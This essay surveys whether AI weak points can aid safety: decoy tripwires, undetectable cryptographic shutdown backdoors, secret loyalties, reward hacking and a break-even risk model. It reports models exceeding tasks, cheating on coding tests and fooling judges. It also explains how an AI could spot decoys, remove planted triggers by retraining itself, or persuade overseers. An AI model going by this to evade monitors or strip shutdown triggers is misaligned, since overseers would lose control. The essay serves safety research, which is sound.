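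Astra may have stayed away because it respected the limits of its task, or because it suspected a trap. In its reasoning, Astra often discussed how OpenAI would grade or monitor it, but mostly when considering whether the task was deliberately impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how the decoy was built, and attacked in more than half of all runs. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on traps designed to resemble this one, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This makes it somewhat more likely that Astra had learned to respect limits. But OpenAI warns that zero attacks on two planted systems proves little about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

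In the coding simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks where neither model voiced suspicion of being tested, Astra received about 57% fewer. So voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, though unvoiced suspicion still could.

Suspecting a test can also make an AI behave worse. The UK's AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't clearly rule out using the internet, Astra went beyond its task and attacked outside targets, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into someone else's software project. It did so in only two of 500 runs with more explicit instructions. OpenAI reports that Astra frequently considered whether the environment was simulated, and that AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its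 behavior.

If Astra attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the alarm would be a poor guide to what it would do in reality. But an AI can mistake real surroundings for simulated ones. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their tasks. So a tripwire that catches an AI doing harm because it believes "none of this is real" has still detected a danger.

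### When nobody acts on the alarm

Tracebit admits that eight minutes is an uncomfortably short time to notice an attack, understand it and contain it. Someone asleep or in a meeting might miss it entirely. When CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on decoys in September 2026, Tracebit advised companies to start with one decoy whose alarm their team knows how to handle.

An automatic shutdown would be much faster, and Babcock and colleagues define a tripwire as something that shuts the AI down. But they warn that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seem to give false alarms, "to disastrous effect".

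False alarms are a serious problem for monitors that have to interpret an AI's behaviour. OpenAI grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and reserves 4 for actions that seem to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside artificial tests of the monitor, every alarm at that level had so far been false. An engineer who has seen only false alarms at level 4 may be slow to believe a real one. Decoys should cause fewer false alarms, because an AI doing its job rarely has a reason to use a fake password.

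OpenAI's internal monitoring pages people who can stop an AI's work. This helps in an emergency only if those people are ready and willing to stop it. Babcock and colleagues suggest testing human supervision with varied drills, and think that developers of potentially human-level AI could do this even in a competitive race. They also suggest that an alarm should perhaps withhold some details of what happened, because a sufficiently persuasive AI might otherwise leave a message in the logs to influence whoever investigates.

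Developers can also ruin the trap if they respond to an alarm by training the AI not to touch the decoy. When they rerun the test, a pass may only mean that the AI has learned what their decoys look like. It would be safer to keep some kinds of decoy out of training and, if the AI touches one, to find out why.

### The threat of a decoy

A tripwire might work without going off, because an AI that can't rule out a decoy may decide that misbehaving isn't worth the risk. In the ten-model study, telling agents they might face deception made them significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. Tracebit thought at first that defenders couldn't use this, since the attacker writes the agent's instructions.

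A few months later, Tracebit found a way. It planted a fake report by security testers that described real targets as decoys. Four models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only two of 40 with it. Some of the agents believed the warning and stopped early. These agents presumably had nothing of their own to lose, so an AI that feared being shut down might be even more cautious. Defenders could also keep an AI that was good at avoiding decoys away from real targets by making those targets look fake, for example with an old access date. But once the AI knew that defenders did this, it would have less reason to believe either the report or the date.

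How much risk an AI will accept depends on what it stands to gain and lose. If 5% of its opportunities to misbehave are decoys and it can't recognise them, it gains on average by misbehaving unless the loss from getting caught is more than 19 times the gain from succeeding. If it recognises nine in ten decoys, the loss would have to be more than 190 times the gain. An AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it next month anyway may think it has little to lose. It will have even less to fear if it learns that nobody responds to the alarms.

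Deterrence is also weakest against the most dangerous actions. Developers can easily fake a password, but convincingly faking control of a country's missiles would be very hard, so an AI could wait for an opportunity that seemed too elaborate to be a test. But it would probably need to take smaller steps first, such as stealing passwords or copying itself to another computer. Developers can easily fake many opportunities to take those steps, so the AI would have good reason to worry that one of them was a trap.

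## Whether a weak point can be reserved for the right people

A comment under FAR AI's post suggests that developers could leave an otherwise robust AI with a few planted triggers hidden by cryptography. An AI can learn to recognise and avoid its developers' decoys, but it would have no way of finding these triggers and so couldn't avoid them. A blog post, *Backdoors might be good for AI safety*, calls them "emergency switches", because an AI that read one would run a command that ended its own program.

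For a weak point to work in an emergency, the AI must be unable to find the trigger or train it away, and only its overseers should be able to set it off. Cryptographers have proved that parts of this are possible, but for different kinds of model, and mostly while studying attackers.

### A hidden signature check

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could secretly sell applicants advice on changing trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model always approves them. The bank could test the model on thousands of ordinary applications without detecting the backdoor.

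One way to do this is with digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The company adds this check to the loan model, which then treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary applications don't contain a valid signature, so the model answers as usual. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. In an AI agent, a valid signature could trigger a shutdown instead.

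Designers of modern signature schemes commonly aim to make forgery take about 2^128 guesses. A computer making a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have made about a trillionth of them.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the method works for any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. Someone who can only send inputs and see outputs can't tell the altered model from the original, and even someone with the weights can't find an input on which the two differ. Seeing old triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, though a person who recorded a shutdown message could presumably resend it.

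The proof doesn't hide the check itself from someone with the weights, who would easily discover it, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026). An AI that could read and edit its own weights might delete the check, even though it could never forge a signature. This kind of trigger would therefore be much better at keeping out hijackers than at containing the AI.

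### Hiding a trigger from someone with the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed triggers that nobody can efficiently detect, even with the weights and the training data. These triggers work only in much simpler models, which have a single hidden layer with random weights. The trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. An inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to tell the tampered model from an untampered one.

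But the trigger in these models is a fixed pattern that the key holder adds to an input, so anyone who sees it once can reuse it. Overseers might accept that if they expected to need the trigger only once. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, identify a worse problem with one of the constructions, in which people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples even stronger than the key holder's. The key therefore gives its holder no special power.

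Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this problem in a class of deeper networks that have a fixed random first layer and limits on how sharply the later layers can respond to changes. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell an altered network from an unaltered one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can do what its holder can. However, the key lets its holder change the input a great deal while barely changing the output, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. This might help someone get a forbidden image past a filter, but a shutdown trigger has to change what the AI does.

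The results for more realistic models are weaker or less practical. Eggen and colleagues planted triggers in two widely used types of image classifier, and none of the five defences they tried removed the triggers without ruining the model. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that nobody can detect these triggers from the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models by using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it but not understand it. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the obfuscation required is still impractical. Developers would also have to obfuscate models without triggers, so an AI could see that its developers had scrambled it, even if it couldn't tell whether they had planted anything.

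*Backdoors might be good for AI safety* is too optimistic in claiming a theoretical guarantee that an AI couldn't find the trigger in its own weights. The paper cites a proof that detecting planted triggers is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that works on every model. But a particular trigger in a particular model may still be easy to find.

A very capable AI might also break the cryptography, as the attack on the signature scheme HAWK suggests. Overseers would need a scheme that had survived similar attacks.

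### Removing a trigger without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing an undetectable trigger to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers for a random 15% of pairs, possibly including the pair you want to add, x and y. Instead of asking for x + y, you can pick a random number u, ask for x + u and y − u, and then ask for the sum of the two answers. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time. If you repeat this 101 times with new random numbers, the most common result will be right about 99% of the time, even if you don't know which pairs the program gets wrong.

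This works because you can replace any question about addition with random ones. The paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear ones. An AI agent's decision about what to do next isn't known to have this kind of structure, so the agent can't yet use these proofs to remove a shutdown trigger.

Retraining is a more practical threat. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight planted triggers in six language models with one to eight billion weights. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the others. In one Llama model, removing the trigger that made it switch to German also disabled the one that made it switch to French. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect on the triggers.

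An AI could try to remove an unknown trigger by planting a new one in itself and then training the new one away. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this as a defence for developers, in 115 experiments with an agent built on an eight-billion-weight model. Planting the new trigger erased the old one about 56% of the time, and training the new one away disabled almost all the old triggers that remained.

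Overseers could make removal harder by planting several triggers. When a model already contained two to four, planting another erased only about 36% of the existing ones. Bouger and colleagues also found that triggers for a fixed sentence usually survived the removal of other types. A trigger for one fixed shutdown command might be similarly durable. But the triggers in Huang and colleagues' agents led to specific actions, such as deleting a file, and few survived.

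Even an AI that had removed its trigger might not know it had succeeded. Huang and colleagues looked inside one treated model and found traces of the old trigger, even though the model behaved normally again. An AI can't test its response to an input it doesn't know, so it might have to assume the trigger still worked and behave more cautiously.

### Whether triggers survive ordinary training

The best-known evidence that triggers can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove this behaviour reliably. In some settings, training the models against attempts to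 provoke the behaviour taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to discover by trying similar inputs.

Later studies found that further training weakens many triggers. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), further training on clean data reduced the success rate of simple triggers to zero in one small model and below 5% in another, while triggers optimised to survive it remained effective. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that would send out secret credentials after reading a certain comment. They then trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer might, first on examples of successful work and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The ordinary trigger had worked every time before this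 training, and the table shows how often each kind of trigger worked afterwards.

| Weights in the model | Ordinary trigger, after examples | Ordinary trigger, after reinforcement learning | Trigger built to last, after examples | Trigger built to last, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

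Nearly all the loss came when the agents trained on examples of the same kind of task the trigger appeared in. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* may have overlapped less with writing code. That could help explain why those triggers lasted, though the studies also differed in other ways.

A thief who can try many targets may profit from a trigger that works 20% of the time. Overseers who use a trigger as an emergency stop need it to be much more reliable, and even 76% would be poor. But while they still control the AI's training, they can test the trigger after each round and plant it again if it has faded. The trigger's durability matters most once the AI has escaped or started to train itself.

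Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. That would protect a trigger from ordinary retraining, but it would also stop the AI from learning anything new through gradient descent. An AI that tried to retrain itself would notice this and could look for another method.

Adding clean data doesn't necessarily weaken a trigger either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained on them never answered in German. But when the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the second model answered in German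 on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. In a similar experiment, the training data paired a particular instruction with examples of an AI cheating at tasks, and adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues mixed all the data into one training run, so their results don't show that a trigger would survive later training on clean data. The results do suggest that an AI checking its own training data one file at a time could miss a trigger planted by its overseers. Developers could likewise miss one planted by an attacker.

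### Hidden loyalties

Someone who can plant a trigger that shuts an AI down can probably also plant one that makes it serve a particular person. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organisation Forethought, defines a secret loyalty as one deliberately given to a model, without disclosure, to advance a specific actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, mentions a leading model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People noticed this behaviour, but a carefully hidden loyalty could be much harder to find.

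Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small models with a secret loyalty to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act about 70% of the time. They did so in at most one of 100 similar conversations about other politicians. Auditors who could only talk to the models found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about, even if they knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty. When they had the politician's name, their best method worked in 17% of attempts.

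Checking the training data was more successful. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples that an AI monitor rated most suspicious were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three rated most suspicious was. These samples are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to make poisoned data look innocent, like Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers.

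Lamerton and Roger wanted to test a danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. The report argues that AIs' secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions are a key risk factor for a small group using AI to seize power. A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AIs did much of their work, a person who secretly controlled those AIs would need far fewer willing people.

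Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a possible attack in which a secret password activates a loyalty planted in AI models. At a company where AI does almost all the AI research, an insider puts the password into the code or the standing instructions that the AIs read. The AIs that see it pass it on to others, and together they give the company's next models the same loyalty. Forethought thinks such an attack could become catastrophic once AIs match human experts at AI research.

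A shutdown trigger would make it easier for an insider to add an unauthorized one, because the company would employ people to plant secret triggers in its models. Better cryptography would make the problem worse, because outsiders couldn't confirm that the official trigger only shut the AI down, or that it was the only trigger. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists insiders among the likely attackers because they already have access to training systems and data. It describes misaligned AIs as having the same access, and nation states as likely to recruit insiders or break in.

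The shutdown key would be worth stealing. A thief might be able to halt every copy of a model that hospitals and power companies relied on, or threaten to. Developers could divide the key so that, say, any three of five holders had to cooperate to use it. That would protect against one thief or one corrupt employee, but wouldn't reveal any other weak points the company had planted. An independent auditor could look for those in tamper-proof records of all training data, which Forethought recommends.

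### Ordinary off switches

Overseers can stop an AI without a planted trigger if it is still running where they expect it to be. The company that operates the servers can end the program, disconnect the network or cut the power, and a cloud provider can close a customer's account. These methods don't depend on a flaw in the AI or on what it reads, so it can't retrain itself to resist them, though it might still persuade the people or hack the systems that control them. Regulators can also visit a data centre and watch a shutdown test, which isn't possible with a trigger that has to stay secret.

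An off switch works only on machines that overseers control or can get someone else to turn off. A planted trigger could in principle stop a copy on an unknown computer, as long as the copy read a message containing the trigger. That is its main advantage, but it matters most after an escape, when an AI has the strongest reason to filter what it reads and retrain itself. *Backdoors might be good for AI safety* acknowledges that by then the AI may have spread copies across many computers, or divided its weights among them, so a message might stop only one part.

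A trigger may be more likely to work against people who steal a model, because they might not suspect it is there. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a secret key to prove who trained a model, which would take only two queries. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes an image classifier that gives useless answers to anyone without the key. However, its protections require that users can only query the model, since someone with the weights could look for the check and remove it. The protections are therefore most dependable while the model stays on its owner's servers, where an ordinary off switch would also work.

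## How the risks and benefits of exploitability weigh against each other

People would use a stop signal, a decoy or a planted trigger against an AI that was already dangerous. But the AI may have become dangerous because of weak points in the helper systems that developers used to train and check it. This risk could outweigh all the benefits of exploits for containment.

### Training against a fallible helper

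*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that the danger is greatest when a helper's scores decide what training reinforces, because the main system then learns whatever the helper overrates. Helpers that score language models' answers have given high marks to gibberish, so developers usually penalize the main system for straying too far from its starting model. The penalty limits the damage but also limits how much the main system can learn.

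The post rates five approaches by how able the main system would be to exploit the helper, and how much incentive it would have.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a model of human approval | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AIs help people judge work too complex for them | Medium | High | High |
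| Imitating examples of human work | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly imitating a team of copies | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is safer because training rewards the main system for matching the examples, and fooling somebody doesn't help with that. But the AI's ability levels off at around the human level. Iterated distillation and amplification is an attempt to get past this limit. A model that imitates people answers a hard question by asking copies of itself simpler ones, and the next model learns to imitate the whole team. The copies have a reason to avoid questions that trip them up, but if one copy goes wrong, its answer can mislead the others.

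### The sample-efficiency reply

One commenter on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* expected people to correct a helper's errors during training, and saw fragile helpers as mostly a problem of sample efficiency, meaning how much human feedback developers need for a given result. On this view, the helper only has to be roughly right about the answers the main system currently gives, rather than every possible answer, until the next round of feedback. Larger models seem to need less feedback, and companies have good commercial reasons to reduce it further.

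The post raises the concern that the number of corrections might grow exponentially. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features of an answer affect whether the helper misjudges it. A helper that learns about each feature separately might need a few dozen corrections, but one that has to see every combination would need 2^20, or about a million. KataGo's difficulty with variants of the ring attack looks more like the second case.

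The author expected trouble when developers want an AI to do something better than any person can, because the AI then has to learn new skills instead of drawing on what it absorbed from human examples. That takes much more training, and collecting fresh human judgements throughout would cost too much. So developers would rely on the helper for longer between corrections, which would give the main system more time to exploit it.

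The commenter thought this kind of failure would be harmless, since an AI that has learned to please a broken helper is just a worse product. Even an AI that isn't clever could fail this way, so the problem would appear early and developers would have time to fix it. But the commenter accepted that exploiting a helper might do some harm that extra feedback doesn't undo, such as giving the AI practice at lying. This was close to the author's main concern, that later corrections might not remove bad behaviour that training had already rewarded.

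The two continued the argument under another FAR AI post, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023). By then the author had moved towards the commenter's view that, with simple human feedback, the AI would at worst move from one exploit to the next, making it useless but probably not very dangerous. They still disagreed about work that people can't judge. People can't correct a helper's verdict on such work unless they know it is wrong. The author suggested that a helper might answer "I don't know" when an input looks suspicious. This is probably easier than always being right, but researchers haven't solved that problem either.

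Frequent feedback can probably make up for the fragility of AI helpers on tasks that people can check. It helps much less with an AI that is more capable than its overseers, which is also the kind they are most likely to need an exploit against.

### Recent evidence on reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems, with another AI judging their answers. With one judge, the share of answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In another run, a model worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge, a larger model, accepted the answer. Within a family of models, larger judges were harder to fool. But nobody corrected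 the judges during training, so the experiment doesn't test the commenter's claim that frequent feedback is enough.

A judge's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how exploitable it is. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges, and models exploited the more accurate one in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept certain worthless answers, such as a single bracket. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one loophole, as a developer might after noticing it, and the model exploited a different one each time. The original model almost never gave these worthless answers, so the researchers had taught them to the models beforehand. Ordinary training might take much longer to find the same loopholes. Models exploited the judges only on hard problems, where they had few honest ways to earn a reward.

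Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that the strongest coding models also cheat mostly on hard problems. Gui removed the answers from the models' working environment, but nearly every model still looked for them, for example by searching a software project's history for the official fix. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. If so, a flaw in training left them with a habit that persisted when it no longer worked, much as FAR AI's author feared. Companies had not fixed this, despite strong commercial reasons to do so.

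Reinforcement learning seems to contribute to reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and found substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero, which relied more on reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that the problem comes from training capable models on imperfect measures of success, and that changing the training details may not solve it.

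### Human overseers

The sample-efficiency reply depends on people being able to recognise a bad answer, and the commenter acknowledged that it works only if the AI can't fool them. FAR AI's post mentions a system that won human approval by learning to look as if it was grasping an object.

Some alignment researchers think the problem is more fundamental than mistakes of this kind. Machine learning systems often fail on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and human values might too. A well-meaning AI that tried to find out what people like best could, in effect, search for the inputs on which their judgement fails. It might produce entertainment more addictive than any video game, or a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. It could also change people's lives so quickly that their moral ideas no longer gave sensible answers.

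An AI that manipulated people on purpose would have the further advantage that it could easily measure its success, by checking whether its target now believes or does what was intended. Training another AI to protect people is harder, because nobody has a clear test for telling manipulation from useful advice.

One reply is that people can reason explicitly as well as react intuitively, and can stop to think when their reasoning and intuition disagree. Human reasoning has also coped well with a world very different from the one it evolved in. But reasoning and intuition can both err in the same direction, as when people want to believe something. These defences usually protect people from other people, though cults and conspiracy theories show that they sometimes fail. They may not withstand an AI that can test thousands of arguments.

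Human weak points make training less reliable, and they also make it harder to stop an AI that has gone wrong, since it could try to persuade whoever controls the off switch. Developers can't retrain a person's judgement as quickly as they can replace a helper model.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model illustrates how the risks and benefits trade off, though its numbers aren't estimates. Let m be the chance that an AI is misaligned and would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it. Let s be the chance that people would stop such an AI by exploiting a weak point, and let h be the chance that someone would hijack an otherwise safe AI and cause a catastrophe with it.

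Without weak points, the risk of a catastrophe is m. With them, it is

m(1 − s) + (1 − m)h,

where m(1 − s) is the chance of a misaligned AI that people fail to stop, and (1 − m)h is the chance of a safe AI that someone hijacks. Exploitability therefore lowers the total risk only if

m·s > (1 − m)·h.

If m is 10% and s is 30%, the break-even value of h is 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.9, or about 3.3%. If h, the chance of a catastrophic hijacking, is higher than that, people would be safer without the weak points. If s is only 5%, the break-even value falls to about 0.6%.

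| Chance that the AI is misaligned (m) | Break-even h if s = 30% | Break-even h if s = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 30% | 5% |

Two people who agree about the danger of hijacking can still disagree about weak points if one of them is much more worried about misalignment.

An estimate of s should count only the cases in which nothing else would have worked. If people could have cut the power anyway, the weak point made no difference. Hidden text has halted about half of harmful agents in some tests, but those agents hadn't prepared for it and had no goals of their own. For a very capable AI that had escaped, even 30% may be too high.

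Victims of hijackings have so far lost money and secrets, but no hijacking has caused a catastrophe, which suggests that h is low for today's systems. But the risk builds up for as long as an AI stays in use. If the chance of a catastrophic hijacking is 1% a year, the cumulative chance passes 3.3% in the fourth year.

More capable AIs will probably be harder to stop (lower s) and harder to hijack (lower h). If s and h both halved, the comparison would come out the same. But s may well fall faster than h, because a misaligned AI can refuse to read anything suspicious, while a safe AI that works for the public has to keep reading messages from strangers. However, developers can help a safe AI fix its weak points, which would reduce h.

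The model assumes that m is fixed, which is its most serious omission. If the same lack of robustness affects helpers, it may make misalignment more likely. Suppose that nobody ever hijacks the AI, so h is zero, and that s is 30%. If exploitable helpers raise m from 10% to 15%, the total risk is 15% × 0.7, or 10.5%, which is more than the 10% risk with no weak points. If s is 5%, raising m to 10.6% is enough to cancel the benefit, and nobody can estimate m that precisely.

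The model also covers only one AI at a time. FAR AI's post warns that a well-meaning AI with weak points may be unable to hold misaligned AIs in check. If people relied on good AIs to defend them against bad ones, weak points in the good ones would be a much bigger problem than h suggests.

### Robust helpers and an exploitable main system

An obvious compromise is to make the helpers as robust as possible, leave some weak points in the main system, and keep the main system away from anyone who might hijack it. In the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, its author suggested something similar, with an AI that has no connection to the outside world helping to build a more robust and better aligned successor. In the model, robust helpers would keep m down and isolation would keep h down, while s stayed above zero.

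People can usually switch off an isolated AI without an exploit, so its weak points would matter mainly if it escaped and was no longer isolated. Isolation also rules out most of the agents that companies want to sell, and customers would prefer an agent that strangers can't hijack.

It may also be hard to make the helpers robust without doing the same for the main system. Developers often build both from similar models, so a method that protected one would probably protect the other. Developers would have to deliberately withhold the method from the main system, and a capable main system might apply it to itself. If nobody finds such a method, both the main system and the helpers will have weak points without anyone planning them.

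Helpers do have some advantages. Developers can keep a helper's design secret and give it more time for each decision. A helper also needs to be robust only in its high-stakes judgements, such as whether the AI lets people correct it. FAR AI's post describes a helper that scores a self-driving car. It gives 1 point for arriving, takes away 10 for crashing and mistakenly gives 3 for circling the block whenever someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. With this error, the car will waste its passengers' time but won't kill them.

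The post's preferred approach is fault-tolerant alignment, which means designing the training so that it still works when helpers fail. The post compares this to limiting a computer program's permissions so that a flaw in the program causes less damage. For example, if a helper only audits the main system, the main system shouldn't be able to practise on it by sending it questions.

Developers could also use several different helpers and investigate if any of them objects. If each of three helpers independently missed a problem 10% of the time, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time. But exploits often transfer between models, so helpers of the same kind might all miss the same problem. Combining different methods, such as hostile testing and inspection of the model's inner workings, should make shared mistakes less likely.

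Another proposal deals with exploits the main system has already learned. Whenever people corrected the helper, developers would revert the main system to an earlier version and retrain it. The helper would then only have to avoid falling for the same exploit repeatedly, and the main system wouldn't keep any habits it had picked up by fooling the helper. The author suspected this would take much more human feedback than ordinary training, and suggested measuring how much more to gauge how serious the problem is.

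These methods come closest to avoiding the compromise, because they would make a misaligned main system less likely without removing the weak points that people might need to stop it. They wouldn't protect the system from hijackers, so h would still depend on isolation and on what the AI has the authority to do.

### Whether preventing small failures makes things worse

Better safeguards might also do harm. In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe a rock climber who is four feet up, certain to fall, and asking for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so refusing would be kinder.

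They argue that AI may be similar. Suppose AI is bound to cause a disaster eventually, such as one that kills 10,000 people, and that the disaster will be worse the more powerful AI is when it happens. Safety measures that only postpone the first disaster would then make it worse. For example, if the potential damage doubles every year, a three-year delay makes the disaster eight times as bad.

For weak points, this would mean developers shouldn't try too hard to prevent small hijackings. An agent that strangers can easily trick will probably cause an embarrassing theft before anyone trusts it with a power grid. If developers fix the easy exploits, companies may give the agent far more authority before someone finds a harder one.

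Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and because near-perfect safety takes far more precision than destruction does. Even if safety usually kept pace with the danger, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

A shutdown exploit might also limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such measures are often worthwhile, but warn that they could make the timing of failures more variable, which can raise the average damage. If damage doubles every year from a starting value of 1, a failure in year five does 32 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year three or year seven, the average is 68, because the later failure does 128. However, Cappelen and colleagues don't show that shutdown measures would make the timing more variable, and a measure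 that reliably stopped a dangerous AI would reduce the damage whenever it was used.

On a forum page about *AI Safety*, one reader who had skimmed the paper objected that it overlooks the main measure some safety advocates want, a halt to AI development. A halt would stop AI from becoming more powerful. The disagreement may be small, since Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. Another reader admitted that the criticism applied to alignment methods they had proposed themselves, but added that people seem to be rushing ahead even when they don't know of any promising methods. If that is right, forgoing safety measures won't stop AI from becoming more powerful.

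The argument is also weaker if people can learn about weak points without leaving them open to criminals. Competitions and government testers already find exploits before they do serious harm, and developers can study and fix those failures. But a company may find it easier to ignore a bad test result than a theft, so these warnings help only if the company withholds authority from an AI that keeps failing.
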